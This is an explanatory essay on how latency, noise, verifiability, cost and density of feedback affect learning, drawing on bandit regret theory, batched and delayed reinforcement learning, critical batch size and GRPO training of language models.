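# Latency, noise, verifiability and cost as separate dimensions of learning feedback

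## What feedback is, and why "fast" and "slow" describe it badly

Feedback is information about how good an action or output was, which a learner can use to change what it does next. A tennis player gets feedback by seeing where the ball lands, a cook by tasting the sauce, and a computer program in training by receiving a numerical score.

Feedback can arrive late, vary at random, be hard to verify or cost a lot, and a field can have any of these problems without the others. People often sort fields into fast ones, such as games and programming, where results come back at once, and slow ones, such as medicine, where results take years. This contrast is handy, but it describes only delay. The problems also need different remedies. More trials help with random variation but don't fix a check that measures the wrong thing, and people just learn the wrong thing sooner if that check is made faster.

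### The loop of trial and error

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard picture, in which an agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a reward, observes the new state and chooses again. The reward is feedback expressed as a number, which the agent tries to increase over the long run. The rule the agent uses to choose actions is called its policy. A chess program's policy determines which move it makes in a given position, and a doctor's policy is the set of habits that lead from symptoms to a treatment.

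A trial is one attempt followed by its feedback. A trial with several steps is an episode, and the number of steps is its horizon. A game of chess runs to about 40 moves and a game of Go to about 200, according to Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, a blog post on where AI can find rewards to learn from. Many rewards are sparse, meaning they are mostly zero or come only at the end. A chess player who learns only who won must work out which of the 40 moves decided the game, a problem called credit assignment.

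An update is a change the learner makes to its policy after some number of trials. A round is a batch of trials run with one policy before an update. A bakery that tries 20 recipes on Monday and draws up new ones on Tuesday has run 20 trials but only one round. The result of the first recipe couldn't inform the twentieth, because the bakers chose all 20 before tasting any. Theorists score a learner over its whole history by its regret, which is the total reward it lost by not using the best policy from the start. A gambler who makes 100 plays on a machine that pays on average five cents less per play than the best one has a regret of five dollars.

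Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this loop to language models. The model is the policy, each answer it writes is a trial, and the reward comes from a verifier. A verifier is any program, model, instrument or person that decides whether an output is correct. In RLVR it is an automatic check, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives unit tests and theorem provers as examples. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction-following. The usual method for turning such rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, the verifier scores each one, and training makes the answers above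 the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The weight on answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, is $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{sd}$, using the group's mean and standard deviation. If the rewards for four answers are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a single update after each batch, so each batch was one round. Its scores came from a learned reward model. GRPO was paired with automatic checks later, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) now describes RLVR as a standard stage of training.

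### Four properties, and bias

Suppose a program is learning to write code, and unit tests check each attempt in one second. Unit tests are small automatic checks that a function returns the right value for a given input. If a queue delayed every result by a week, the results would stay the same and only the latency would change. Latency is the clock time between finishing an action and receiving feedback on it.

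If there is no queue but a faulty cable flips one verdict in ten at random, feedback is prompt again but noisy. Noise is random variation that averages out over repeated trials, so running the tests several times on the same program and taking the majority verdict will nearly always give the correct one.

Suppose someone repairs the cable but deletes every test that involves dates. The results are now prompt and perfectly repeatable, but a program that mishandles leap years passes every time. Verifiability has fallen, which is how far an agreed procedure can establish whether an output met the real goal. If the tests are then restored and their owner charges $1,000 a run, the cost changes. Cost here means the money, computation, materials or labour that one more trial uses, or the harm it does.

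The missing date tests and the faulty cable both produce wrong verdicts, but only the cable's errors wash out. The part of the error that stays, however many trials the learner runs, is bias. A little notation makes the difference plain. Let one piece of feedback be

$$f = q + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is the bias, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is independent from trial to trial, the average of $n$ trials has a random error of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while $b$ stays as it was. With $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 2$, a hundred trials bring the random error down to 1, and ten thousand bring it down to 0.1. By then the learner is very sure of an answer that is off by 2.

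High verifiability means that people have some agreed way to catch a biased check, even though not every check will be unbiased. For example, anyone can run the faulty program on 29 February and look at the result.

Psychologists arrived at much the same division by studying people. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast, and his forecasts kept coming true because his hands were spreading the disease. His feedback was plentiful and clear, and more patients would only have strengthened his confidence.

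Hogarth had earlier called learning environments "wicked" when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and "kind" when it is accurate and plentiful. The 2015 paper defines the terms more precisely by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. In its main example, a manager hires on a test score. If the score predicts performance with some random scatter, the environment is still kind. It becomes wicked if the manager never sees how low scorers would have done, because the firm did not hire them, or if the people hired get excellent mentors who improve their results. Larger samples might not help in such cases. But Hogarth and colleagues add that a manager in a kind environment with heavy noise can predict worse than one in a mildly wicked environment. In the arithmetic above, with $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 2$, noise is likewise the larger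 problem until the 25th trial.

The distinction also applies to machines. In controlled experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examined verifiers that were consistently wrong about outputs with a certain property. Training slowed, stalled or collapsed, depending on the type of error. Earlier work on random verifier errors had not suggested this range of outcomes.

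### Five domains side by side

The table gives rough values for five kinds of work.

| One trial | Latency | Noise | Verifiability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand of poker | Minutes | High: good play often loses | High: the chips give an exact count | Low |
| A short story, judged by a reader | Minutes to hours | Moderate: verdicts shift with reader and mood | Low: no agreed test of a good story | Low: a reader's time |
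| A clinical trial of a drug | Years | High for one patient, low for the average of a large group | High: the outcome is objective, such as survival | High, including risk to patients |
| A particle-physics experiment | Months to years | Low after very many collisions | High: physicists share a statistical standard | Very high |
| Code with good unit tests | Seconds | Almost none | High, as far as the tests reach | A sliver of computing time |

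A scale from fast to slow would put poker, the short story and the code at the same end, although they have little else in common. The poker player's feedback is noisy, but playing more hands averages out the noise. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), count poker among the games people can master, because skill there means finding favourable bets, which pay off over many hands even though some lose. A writer who gathers a thousand readers learns what those readers like on average, but people may still disagree about whether the story is good. Educating Silicon argues that no oracle exists to say which of two essays is the right answer.

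The drug trial and the physics experiment are slow, but both have objective outcomes, so waiting and spending money can produce a trustworthy result. They also show that one property can be traded for another. A single patient's recovery is weak evidence about a drug, so the organisers enrol hundreds or thousands of patients, which reduces noise but raises the cost.

These values can all change within a domain. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find, that preparation can change how hard it is to check an answer. Reading code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written tests with wide coverage, checking any new attempt is quick. Circumstances can also make feedback worse. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, a business writer's reading of Hogarth's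 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, discusses the book's example of emergency-room physicians. Medicine has reliable signs of disease, yet these doctors rarely learn how a treatment turned out, because patients go home to their own physician or move to another ward. If the hospital forwarded the outcomes to them, the doctors would have far better feedback on the same diseases.

Kahneman and Klein report a similar finding from James Shanteau's 1992 review of expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters showed skill, while stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may do well with accounts receivable but much less well with signs of fraud. So even "medicine" or "accounting" is too broad a category to describe with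 one value for each property.

### Earlier lists of what makes feedback good

Several writers have drawn up lists of this kind, and what they include depends a good deal on what they were trying to explain.

Kahneman and Klein asked when to trust a professional's intuition. They came from rival schools, with Kahneman studying errors of judgment and Klein the skill of people like fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have an adequate chance to learn them, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". "Rapid" refers to latency, and "unequivocal" covers verifiability and some of what falls under noise. The need for valid cues, however, is a condition on the environment, not on the feedback. They think there are almost no valid cues for predicting the price of a single stock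 or political events many years off, so even instant, exact and free feedback on such forecasts could fail to produce an expert.

According to Commoncog, Hogarth's 2001 book has readers ask whether their past feedback was clear, whether it was immediate, whether anything compromised it, and how much luck affected it. These questions correspond closely to verifiability, latency, bias and noise. The book leaves out cost, perhaps because it is about judging experience people already have, and the cost of getting that experience is in the past.

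Writers on AI have to consider what the next million trials will cost, and Educating Silicon makes cost one of the two axes of a chart. The chart places domains by how fast and how cheaply they yield a reward, with games in the fast, cheap corner and most physical work in the slow, expensive one. Games have an advantage partly because a game is its own perfect simulator. A chess program trains on the same game it will play, whereas a program trained on simulated driving may do worse on real roads, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Even with fast, cheap feedback, progress can take years. According to the post, DeepMind's first results on Atari video games came in 2013, but AI did not pass human level on all 57 of the standard games until 2020. The post also discusses verifiability, but does not include it in the chart.

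Wei offers the fullest of these lists. A task suits AI training, in his account, to the degree that it has five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is
- fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds
- scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time
- low noise: the result of the check correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem

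His example of a task that fails on speed is a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that benefits the general population would take years.

Two entries look different once noise, bias and cost are separated. Wei's "low noise" covers bias too, because a checker that errs at random and a checker with a blind spot both correlate imperfectly with quality, but repeating the check reduces only the random errors. "Scalable" describes how many trials fit into one round, which is related to cost but not the same. A car crash test, for example, gives an objective result in a fraction of a second, and a manufacturer with enough cars and walls could run a hundred at once, but each test would still destroy a car.

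In a shorter list, quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy says the environment should be resettable, efficient and rewardable. Resettable means that the learner can start a new attempt, which none of the other lists mentions explicitly. This requirement fits best under cost, which is defined to include harm, because a surgeon who makes a fatal mistake cannot begin the same operation again.

Raemon's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, a forum post about training people to think better, describes a common dilemma. The available exercises either give quick, reliable feedback on a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the outcome that matters, which tracks the real aim badly, or they give feedback after a very long time, when luck often swamps the effect of good thinking. The choice is between low latency with bias and high latency with noise, and "fast" and "slow" describe the latency but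 leave out the bias and noise.

### Feedback density

A commenter under Raemon's post proposed three axes for feedback: speed, noise and richness. Archery is fast, since the arrow lands within a second or two. High-frequency trading is fast and very noisy. Forecasting is slow and fairly free of noise, but it lacks richness because months of waiting yield only a few bits of information about each forecast. To address this, the commenter suggested writing down the reasoning behind a forecast, so that the forecaster can use the outcome to correct the whole chain of thought and not just the final number.

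Feedback also has a fifth property, richness or feedback density, which is how much information one trial gives. It can change while latency, noise, verifiability and cost stay fixed. For example, a test suite may print only "failed", or it may print which test failed, on which input, and what the program returned. Both reports take the same time, are equally repeatable, rest on the same tests and cost the same, but a programmer would learn far more from the longer one. Wei's "continuous reward" partly captures this idea, since a score carries more information than a pass or a fail, though less than a list of faults.

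RLVR usually works at the sparse end of this range. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out that the model receives a single verdict on a whole answer, with nothing to show where an error occurred. GRPO also learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. If the model writes 64 answers to a hard question and all of them are wrong, every reward equals the average and every answer gets zero weight. The model then learns nothing from them, even though the verifier was quick, exact and cheap to run.

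## Latency: what waiting costs and how many rounds a problem needs

How much latency hurts a learner depends on what the learner can do in the meantime. An online shop may not find out for an hour whether a visitor bought the product it advertised, but it keeps choosing advertisements for thousands of other visitors. It loses money on the poor choices it makes before the results come in. A plant breeder who needs one harvest to pick the parents of the next generation has to wait a year for each round.

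### Acting before the results arrive

Theorists study the shop's situation as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner faces a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and picks one on each trial. They measure delay in trials, not hours, so a delay of 100 means the learner makes 100 more choices before it sees each result.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds a term to the regret in stochastic problems but multiplies the regret in adversarial ones. In a stochastic problem, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, as with a slot machine. In an adversarial problem, the rewards may change in any way from one trial to the next, as if an opponent were setting them.

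The proof for stochastic problems uses a simple construction. Take any standard algorithm that expects immediate feedback, and place a second program between it and the world that keeps a queue of results for each arm. When the algorithm picks arm 3, the second program looks in the queue for arm 3. If it finds an unused result there, it passes that result on at once, without playing the arm again. If the queue is empty, it plays arm 3 for real, and keeps playing it until some result for arm 3 comes back. An old result is as good as a new one, because both come from the same distribution, so the algorithm learns exactly as it would with no delay. The only loss comes from the extra plays of poor arms during the wait:

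$$R_{\text{delayed}} \le R_{\text{immediate}} + \sum_a \Delta_a G_a$$

Here $\Delta_a$ is how much less arm $a$ pays on average than the best arm, and $G_a$ is the average, over many runs, of the largest number of results from arm $a$ outstanding at once. Suppose a gambler has two machines whose average payouts differ by five cents, and every result arrives within 100 plays. The delay then adds at most 100 × $0.05 = $5 to the bound on regret, however many times the gambler plays.

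In an adversarial problem, an old result may not indicate the arm's current reward, so the queues don't help. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of the algorithm. With a fixed delay of $\tau$ trials, they rotate through $\tau + 1$ copies, so that each copy has its previous result by its next turn. However, each copy learns from only its own share of the trials. For many algorithms, regret over $T$ trials grows like $\sqrt{T}$, which is about 1,000 for a million trials, ignoring constants. With a delay of 99, a hundred copies play 10,000 trials each and have a regret of about 100 each, or 10,000 in total. The delay has multiplied the regret by $\sqrt{\tau + 1}$, which is ten here.

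Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If the opponent changes the rewards only once every 100 trials, the learner finds out about each change just as the next one arrives, so in effect it makes only 10,000 separate decisions, each counting a hundred times. The copies are therefore optimal if the learner can see the reward every arm would have given. The argument doesn't apply to a learner that sees only the reward of the arm it chose, and Joulani and colleagues had no matching lower bound for that case.

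Such a learner can do better than the copies. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) cites a 2016 result by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that puts the optimal regret at order $\sqrt{(A + \tau)T}$ for $A$ arms. With ten arms, a million trials and a delay of 99, that comes to about 10,400, roughly 3.3 times the 3,200 without delay. The rotating copies' regret is about 31,600, or ten times the regret without delay.

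### Delay when each trial has several steps

A doctor who treats a patient over several visits makes a series of decisions, and the record of the whole episode may arrive late. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, in a stochastic environment, delay still only adds a term to the regret. They could not reuse the queues as they were, because filing a result in the right queue requires information about which situations came up in the episode and what the learner did in each, and in their setting this information is late too.

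They also analysed a method that recomputes the policy as soon as anything new arrives, and another that waits until enough new results have built up. For both, the penalty is proportional to the average delay and, apart from logarithmic factors, doesn't grow with the number of episodes. The penalty can still be large, because the bound multiplies the delay by the number of states, the number of actions and the number of steps. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, the delay is multiplied by 4,000, and the bound contains a further factor that depends on the algorithm.

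For adversarial problems with several steps, the best bounds depend on the total delay. Let $K$ be the number of episodes and $D$ the sum of all their delays, counted in episodes. For a learner that sees the losses of all possible actions, Lancewicki and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{K + D}$ and a nearly matching lower bound. For a learner that sees only the losses along its own path, their general bound was of order $(K + D)^{2/3}$. Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) improved this to $\sqrt{K + D}$ in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*. If $K + D$ is a million, this lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring other factors.

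When every episode has the same delay, $\sqrt{K + D}$ gives the familiar multiplier of $\sqrt{\tau + 1}$. The new bounds are more useful when delays are uneven. Suppose that in a million episodes, feedback arrives 10,000 episodes late for one in every thousand and immediately for the rest. The total delay is 10 million, and $\sqrt{K + D}$ is about 3,300. Strict rotation would need 10,001 copies to cover the longest delay, and regret would be about 100,000. A few very late results therefore raise regret much less when the learner doesn't hold everything up for them.

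### How few rounds are enough

All these learners can adjust after every trial, but many real ones can't. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of drug trials, where it is impractical to wait for one patient's outcome before treating the next, so researchers treat groups of patients in parallel. Each group is a round. Learning takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the latency, so a learner with slow feedback needs to use as few rounds as possible.

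For a stochastic bandit, very few are enough. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analysed a method called batched successive elimination. In the first round, the learner tries every arm equally often. It then drops each arm whose average is further below the leader's than chance would plausibly explain, and tries the survivors equally often in the next round. In the last round it uses only the arm with the best average. With $M$ rounds and a fixed number of arms, the regret is of order

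$$T^{1/(2 - 2^{1-M})}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The table works this out for a million trials, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Exponent | Regret over 1,000,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| One per trial | 1/2 | 1,000 |

If each result took a year, a learner could finish four rounds in four years, but one that waited for every result would need a million years to reduce its regret from 1,600 to 1,000.

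The two-round case shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the first round uses $t$ of the $T$ trials. A bad arm may lose up to about one unit per trial, so this round can lose about $t$. The averages are then accurate to about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the arm that looks best may be worse than the true best by about that much per trial. Using it for the remaining trials loses about $T/\sqrt{t}$. A longer first round increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two are equal when $t = T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million trials.

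With three rounds, the same balancing puts the breaks after about 2,700 and 139,000 trials. The early rounds are small because they may include very bad arms, and later ones can be much larger because the remaining arms are all close to the best. Gao and colleagues also proved that no other schedule fixed in advance does better by more than logarithmic factors. Choosing each round's size based on earlier results hardly helps either. The number of rounds needed to match one-at-a-time learning, again up to logarithmic factors, grows like $\log \log T$. With base-2 logarithms, $\log \log T$ is about 4.3 for a million trials and 5.3 for a trillion.

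These figures are for the worst case, in which the arms may be almost equally good. If the arms differ clearly, a fully sequential learner has regret much lower than $\sqrt{T}$, and matching it takes more rounds, of order $\log T$. Esfandiari and colleagues showed that using more rounds than this, even one per trial, reduces the regret by at most a constant factor.

A learner with few rounds also has to plan them well, which can require knowing something about the problem in advance. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) studies the choice between two treatments when the better one depends on the patient. A learner that updates after every patient doesn't need to know beforehand how often the two treatments are nearly tied. With a small fixed number of rounds, not knowing this multiplies the regret by a factor that grows as a power of $T$, the number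 of patients. The penalty disappears, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of rounds reaches the order of $\log \log T$.

Cutting the number of rounds does far more damage in adversarial problems, because the rewards may change completely during a round and the learner cannot respond until the round ends. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that a learner needs at least about $\sqrt{T/A}$ rounds to match the best sequential regret, or about 316 rounds for ten arms and a million trials. With four rounds, its regret is at least of order $T/4$, which is 250,000 compared with 1,600 in the stochastic case.

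### Why long episodes need more rounds

A bandit learner can try every arm from the start, but in a problem with many steps, a learner may have to get the early steps right before it can see the later ones. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked out how this affects the number of rounds needed. They call each round a "deployment", and it can include a large number of episodes.

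Huang and colleagues assumed that $d$ features describe every combination of state and action, and that rewards and the chances of reaching each next state depend linearly on those features. Each episode has a horizon of $H$ steps. If each deployment has to use a single deterministic policy, which never chooses at random, the hardest problems take at least order $dH$ deployments. If the learner can deploy any policy, including a random mixture, they still take about $H$, or more exactly $H/\log_d(NH)$ with $N$ episodes per deployment. Huang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which a longer horizon hardly increased the number of episodes needed. A longer horizon can therefore require many more rounds of deployment even where it requires hardly any more data.

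Huang and colleagues explain the result with an "information boundary". In a corridor of 60 rooms, for example, each room might have ten doors, of which one leads to the next room and nine end the attempt. If a learner that knows nothing sends in a million attempts that pick doors at random, about one of them gets through six doors, because the chance is one in a million. The learner then knows the way through the first six rooms, and the next million attempts can start guessing from there. Reaching the end takes about ten deployments. Ten times as many attempts would move the boundary seven rooms per deployment instead of six, and getting through all 60 rooms in a single deployment would take about $10^{60}$ attempts. Huang and colleagues rule out such numbers by requiring that $N$ grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

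The corridor also shows why deterministic policies need more deployments. With a deterministic policy, every attempt in a deployment goes through the same doors, so even a million attempts test only one new door. With up to ten doors to test in each of 60 rooms, the learner may need about 600 deployments, which is $dH$.

Medicine can have this structure. Huang and colleagues point out that patients may abandon a treatment if an early stage doesn't work, so doctors collect little data on later stages until they have improved the early one. Similarly, a beginner at the video game Breakout never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. The bounds are for the worst case, however, and a learner can avoid them if its episodes start from a wide enough range of states. For example, a trainer who can load a saved game with most of the bricks gone doesn't have to wait for the player to get that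 far.

### Critical batch size

People who train neural networks also have to choose between more rounds and more trials per round. In each update, the training program averages over a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to improve its results. The estimate is noisy when the batch is small and becomes more accurate as the batch grows. Once the batch is large enough to give almost exactly the true direction, doubling it again wastes computation.

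McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with a formula. Let $S$ be the number of updates and $E$ the number of examples that a run uses to reach a given level of performance. Let $S_{\min}$ and $E_{\min}$ be the smallest values that each could take if the other didn't matter. Then

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1, \qquad B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}$$

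and $B_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 updates or a million examples, so that the critical size is 1,000. At that size, a run takes 2,000 updates and two million examples, twice the minimum of each. Batches of 100 would save nearly half the examples but take 11,000 updates. Batches of 10,000 would take only 1,100 updates but use 11 million examples.

The critical size depends mainly on noise. McCandlish and colleagues estimated it by dividing the variance of the gradient from one example by the squared length of the true gradient. This ratio predicted the critical size to within about an order of magnitude in tasks from training a small image model (critical size 20) to playing the video game Dota 2 (over 10 million). They expected sparse rewards and long horizons to raise the critical size. A learner with noisy feedback therefore needs more trials,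 but not necessarily more rounds, because it can run the extra trials in parallel.

The best batch size also changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it as language models learned to predict text, and found that it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with small batches and gradually enlarging them, they trained a model with about a billion parameters to a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates.

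Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, made similar measurements for the reinforcement learning of language models. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. They kept the hardware the same throughout and used each batch of answers for one update. The table shows what it took to reach a score of about 77% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

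| Answers per update | Updates | Total answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Raising the number of answers per update from 1,024 to 8,192 cuts the number of updates by a factor of eight, and the model needs no extra data. Beyond 8,192, it needs 60% more data. The measured data totals are exactly equal across the first range, but the true totals may differ, because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals and the scores at those points varied between 76.7% and 79.6%.

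Each update took longer with a larger batch, about 6 minutes with 1,024 answers and about 34 minutes with 8,192, so the run time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of updates. The run still finished sooner because a computer generates answers more efficiently in large batches, where each read of the model's parameters from memory is shared among more answers. Li and colleagues' rule is that a larger batch saves time if it speeds up the processing of answers by a larger factor than it raises the number of answers needed. They also had to increase the step size as the batches grew. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 answers without doing so, the model needed 67% more answers and the run took 42% longer.

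### How long a round takes in practice

The length of a round varies widely between fields. A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people. The US Food and Drug Administration gives typical lengths of several months for phase 1, several months to two years for phase 2, and one to four years for phase 3. Run back to back, they take from about two years to more than six. The trials start small, with 20 to 100 people in phase 1, and grow to between 300 and 3,000 in phase 3. Batched successive elimination also starts small for a similar reason, which is that an option tested early on is more likely to be a bad one. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, while the later phases test whether the drug works. A company that learns in phase 3 that its drug doesn't work may therefore have spent years on what amounts to a single trial of that molecule.

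At the other extreme, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on the reactions of people using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, there would be about 1,750 rounds a year.

Users respond to a suggested edit within an hour, so latency is only a small part of the cycle. The company also has to gather billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions, turn them into rewards, compute the update, test the new version for unexpected faults and release it. Huang and colleagues mention similar checks in medicine, education and recommendation systems, where collecting data with an existing policy can be much quicker than getting a new policy approved. When processing, testing and approval take up most of a round, faster feedback would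 shorten it only slightly.

In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say they need large batches to see progress, even though feedback arrives quickly. They also expect feedback to slow down as the model takes on longer tasks, because users may return only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer, since the user will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

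### Stale data

Cursor keeps its cycle short partly so that the model it updates is the same as, or close to, the one that produced the data. When the two differ, the data are stale. Similarly, a tennis coach's advice from a month-old video may be right for the serve in the video, but the player has changed the serve since then.

Stale data are common in the reinforcement learning of language models because some answers take much longer to write than others. In synchronous training, the whole system waits for the slowest answer in each batch while expensive machines sit idle. Asynchronous training lets some machines write answers while others update the model, so an answer may begin under one version of the model and reach the trainer several versions later. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer from the lag that builds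 up while the finished answer waits to be used. A stricter limit on the total lag keeps the data fresher but makes machines wait more. Discarding the stalest answers risks losing data on hard problems, whose answers tend to be long and therefore stale.

This link between lag and difficulty can make stale data look worse than they are. *DORA* (2026) examined an asynchronous system that allowed a lag of at most three updates. Fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time, and answers with a lag of one update 55.6%. But the older answers were also 47% longer at the median, and the accuracy gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. This is good evidence that a short lag doesn't lower answer quality, but weaker evidence that it doesn't harm learning, since a correct answer can still give the wrong update if the current model would no longer write it.

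In *GAC* (2026), plain GRPO training got steadily worse as the lag grew and collapsed completely at 32 updates. A correction called gradient alignment control prevented much of this loss. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at a lag of 16 updates averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for the same model trained on fresh data.

The damage from lag also depends on the step size, or learning rate, because a model that takes small steps changes less in 16 updates than one that takes large steps. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. In models with one and three billion parameters, training stayed stable as long as the product $S\eta$ was below a roughly constant limit, so doubling the interval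 meant halving the learning rate. Above the limit, runs collapsed after a time roughly proportional to $1/\eta$. Lowering the learning rate without getting below the limit could therefore delay a collapse but not prevent it, and a run could still be unstable after its rewards had risen for a long time.

In their analysis, staleness adds an error to the update that can keep pushing the model in the same direction. Delay then causes bias, which averaging over more stale answers doesn't remove. The limit on $S\eta$ also restricts how much engineers can gain by refreshing less often. The distance the model moves between refreshes is roughly proportional to $S\eta$, so moving it a given total distance requires a minimum number of refreshes, however many updates fit between them. A correction such as gradient alignment control may allow longer intervals between refreshes.

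## Sparse rewards: how much one trial tells the learner

Feedback can arrive immediately and still contain almost no information. If a reward is nearly always zero, the learner gets the same result on almost every trial, and a result it could have predicted gives it no reason to change anything.

### The combination lock

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates this with a classic problem, the combination lock. As in the previous section's corridor of rooms, a wrong choice ends the attempt, but here each step has two actions and the only reward comes at the end. With 20 steps there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, sequences of actions, and only one leads to the reward. Until the learner finds that sequence, the rewards give it no reason to prefer one action over another. If it acts at random, it needs about a million attempts on average to find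 the sequence, and after a million attempts it still has a 39% chance of never having seen a reward.

The difficulty is that the learner uses only the reward. A learner that also records where each attempt ended needs at most 21 attempts, because each failure shows that the other action was right at that step. A thief gets no such hint from a bicycle lock that stays shut until every digit is right, and so has to try the combinations one by one.

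### The information in a pass or a fail

Information theory measures how much a result tells someone by how surprising it is. A result with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. If a learner passes with probability $p$, the average information in one verdict is the entropy of the pass rate:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average information from a pass/fail trial peaks at 1 bit when the pass rate $p$ is 0.5, and falls to 0.08 bits at $p = 0.01$ and 0.011 bits at $p = 0.001$. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits but occurs only about once in a hundred trials, and each failure carries 0.014 bits. A learner that passes 99% of the time also gets 0.08 bits per trial on average.

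In the 20-step lock, a random attempt gives the learner about 0.00002 bits of information. Specifying the combination takes 20 bits, so at that rate the learner needs about a million attempts. A single demonstration would supply all 20 bits.

### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group, has the same weakness. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update from a group of $G$ answers, $k$ of them correct, points from the incorrect answers towards the correct ones, with a weight of

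$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

In a group of eight answers, the weight is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. One right answer gives two-thirds of the maximum weight, so the main difficulty is getting one. The table shows how often a group contains both right and wrong answers.

| Pass rate | Bits per answer | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
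|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 99.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 83.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Larger groups help, but generating 64 answers takes eight times as much work as generating eight. *DRIFT* (2026) instead treats pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 as the range in which GRPO reliably gets a signal.

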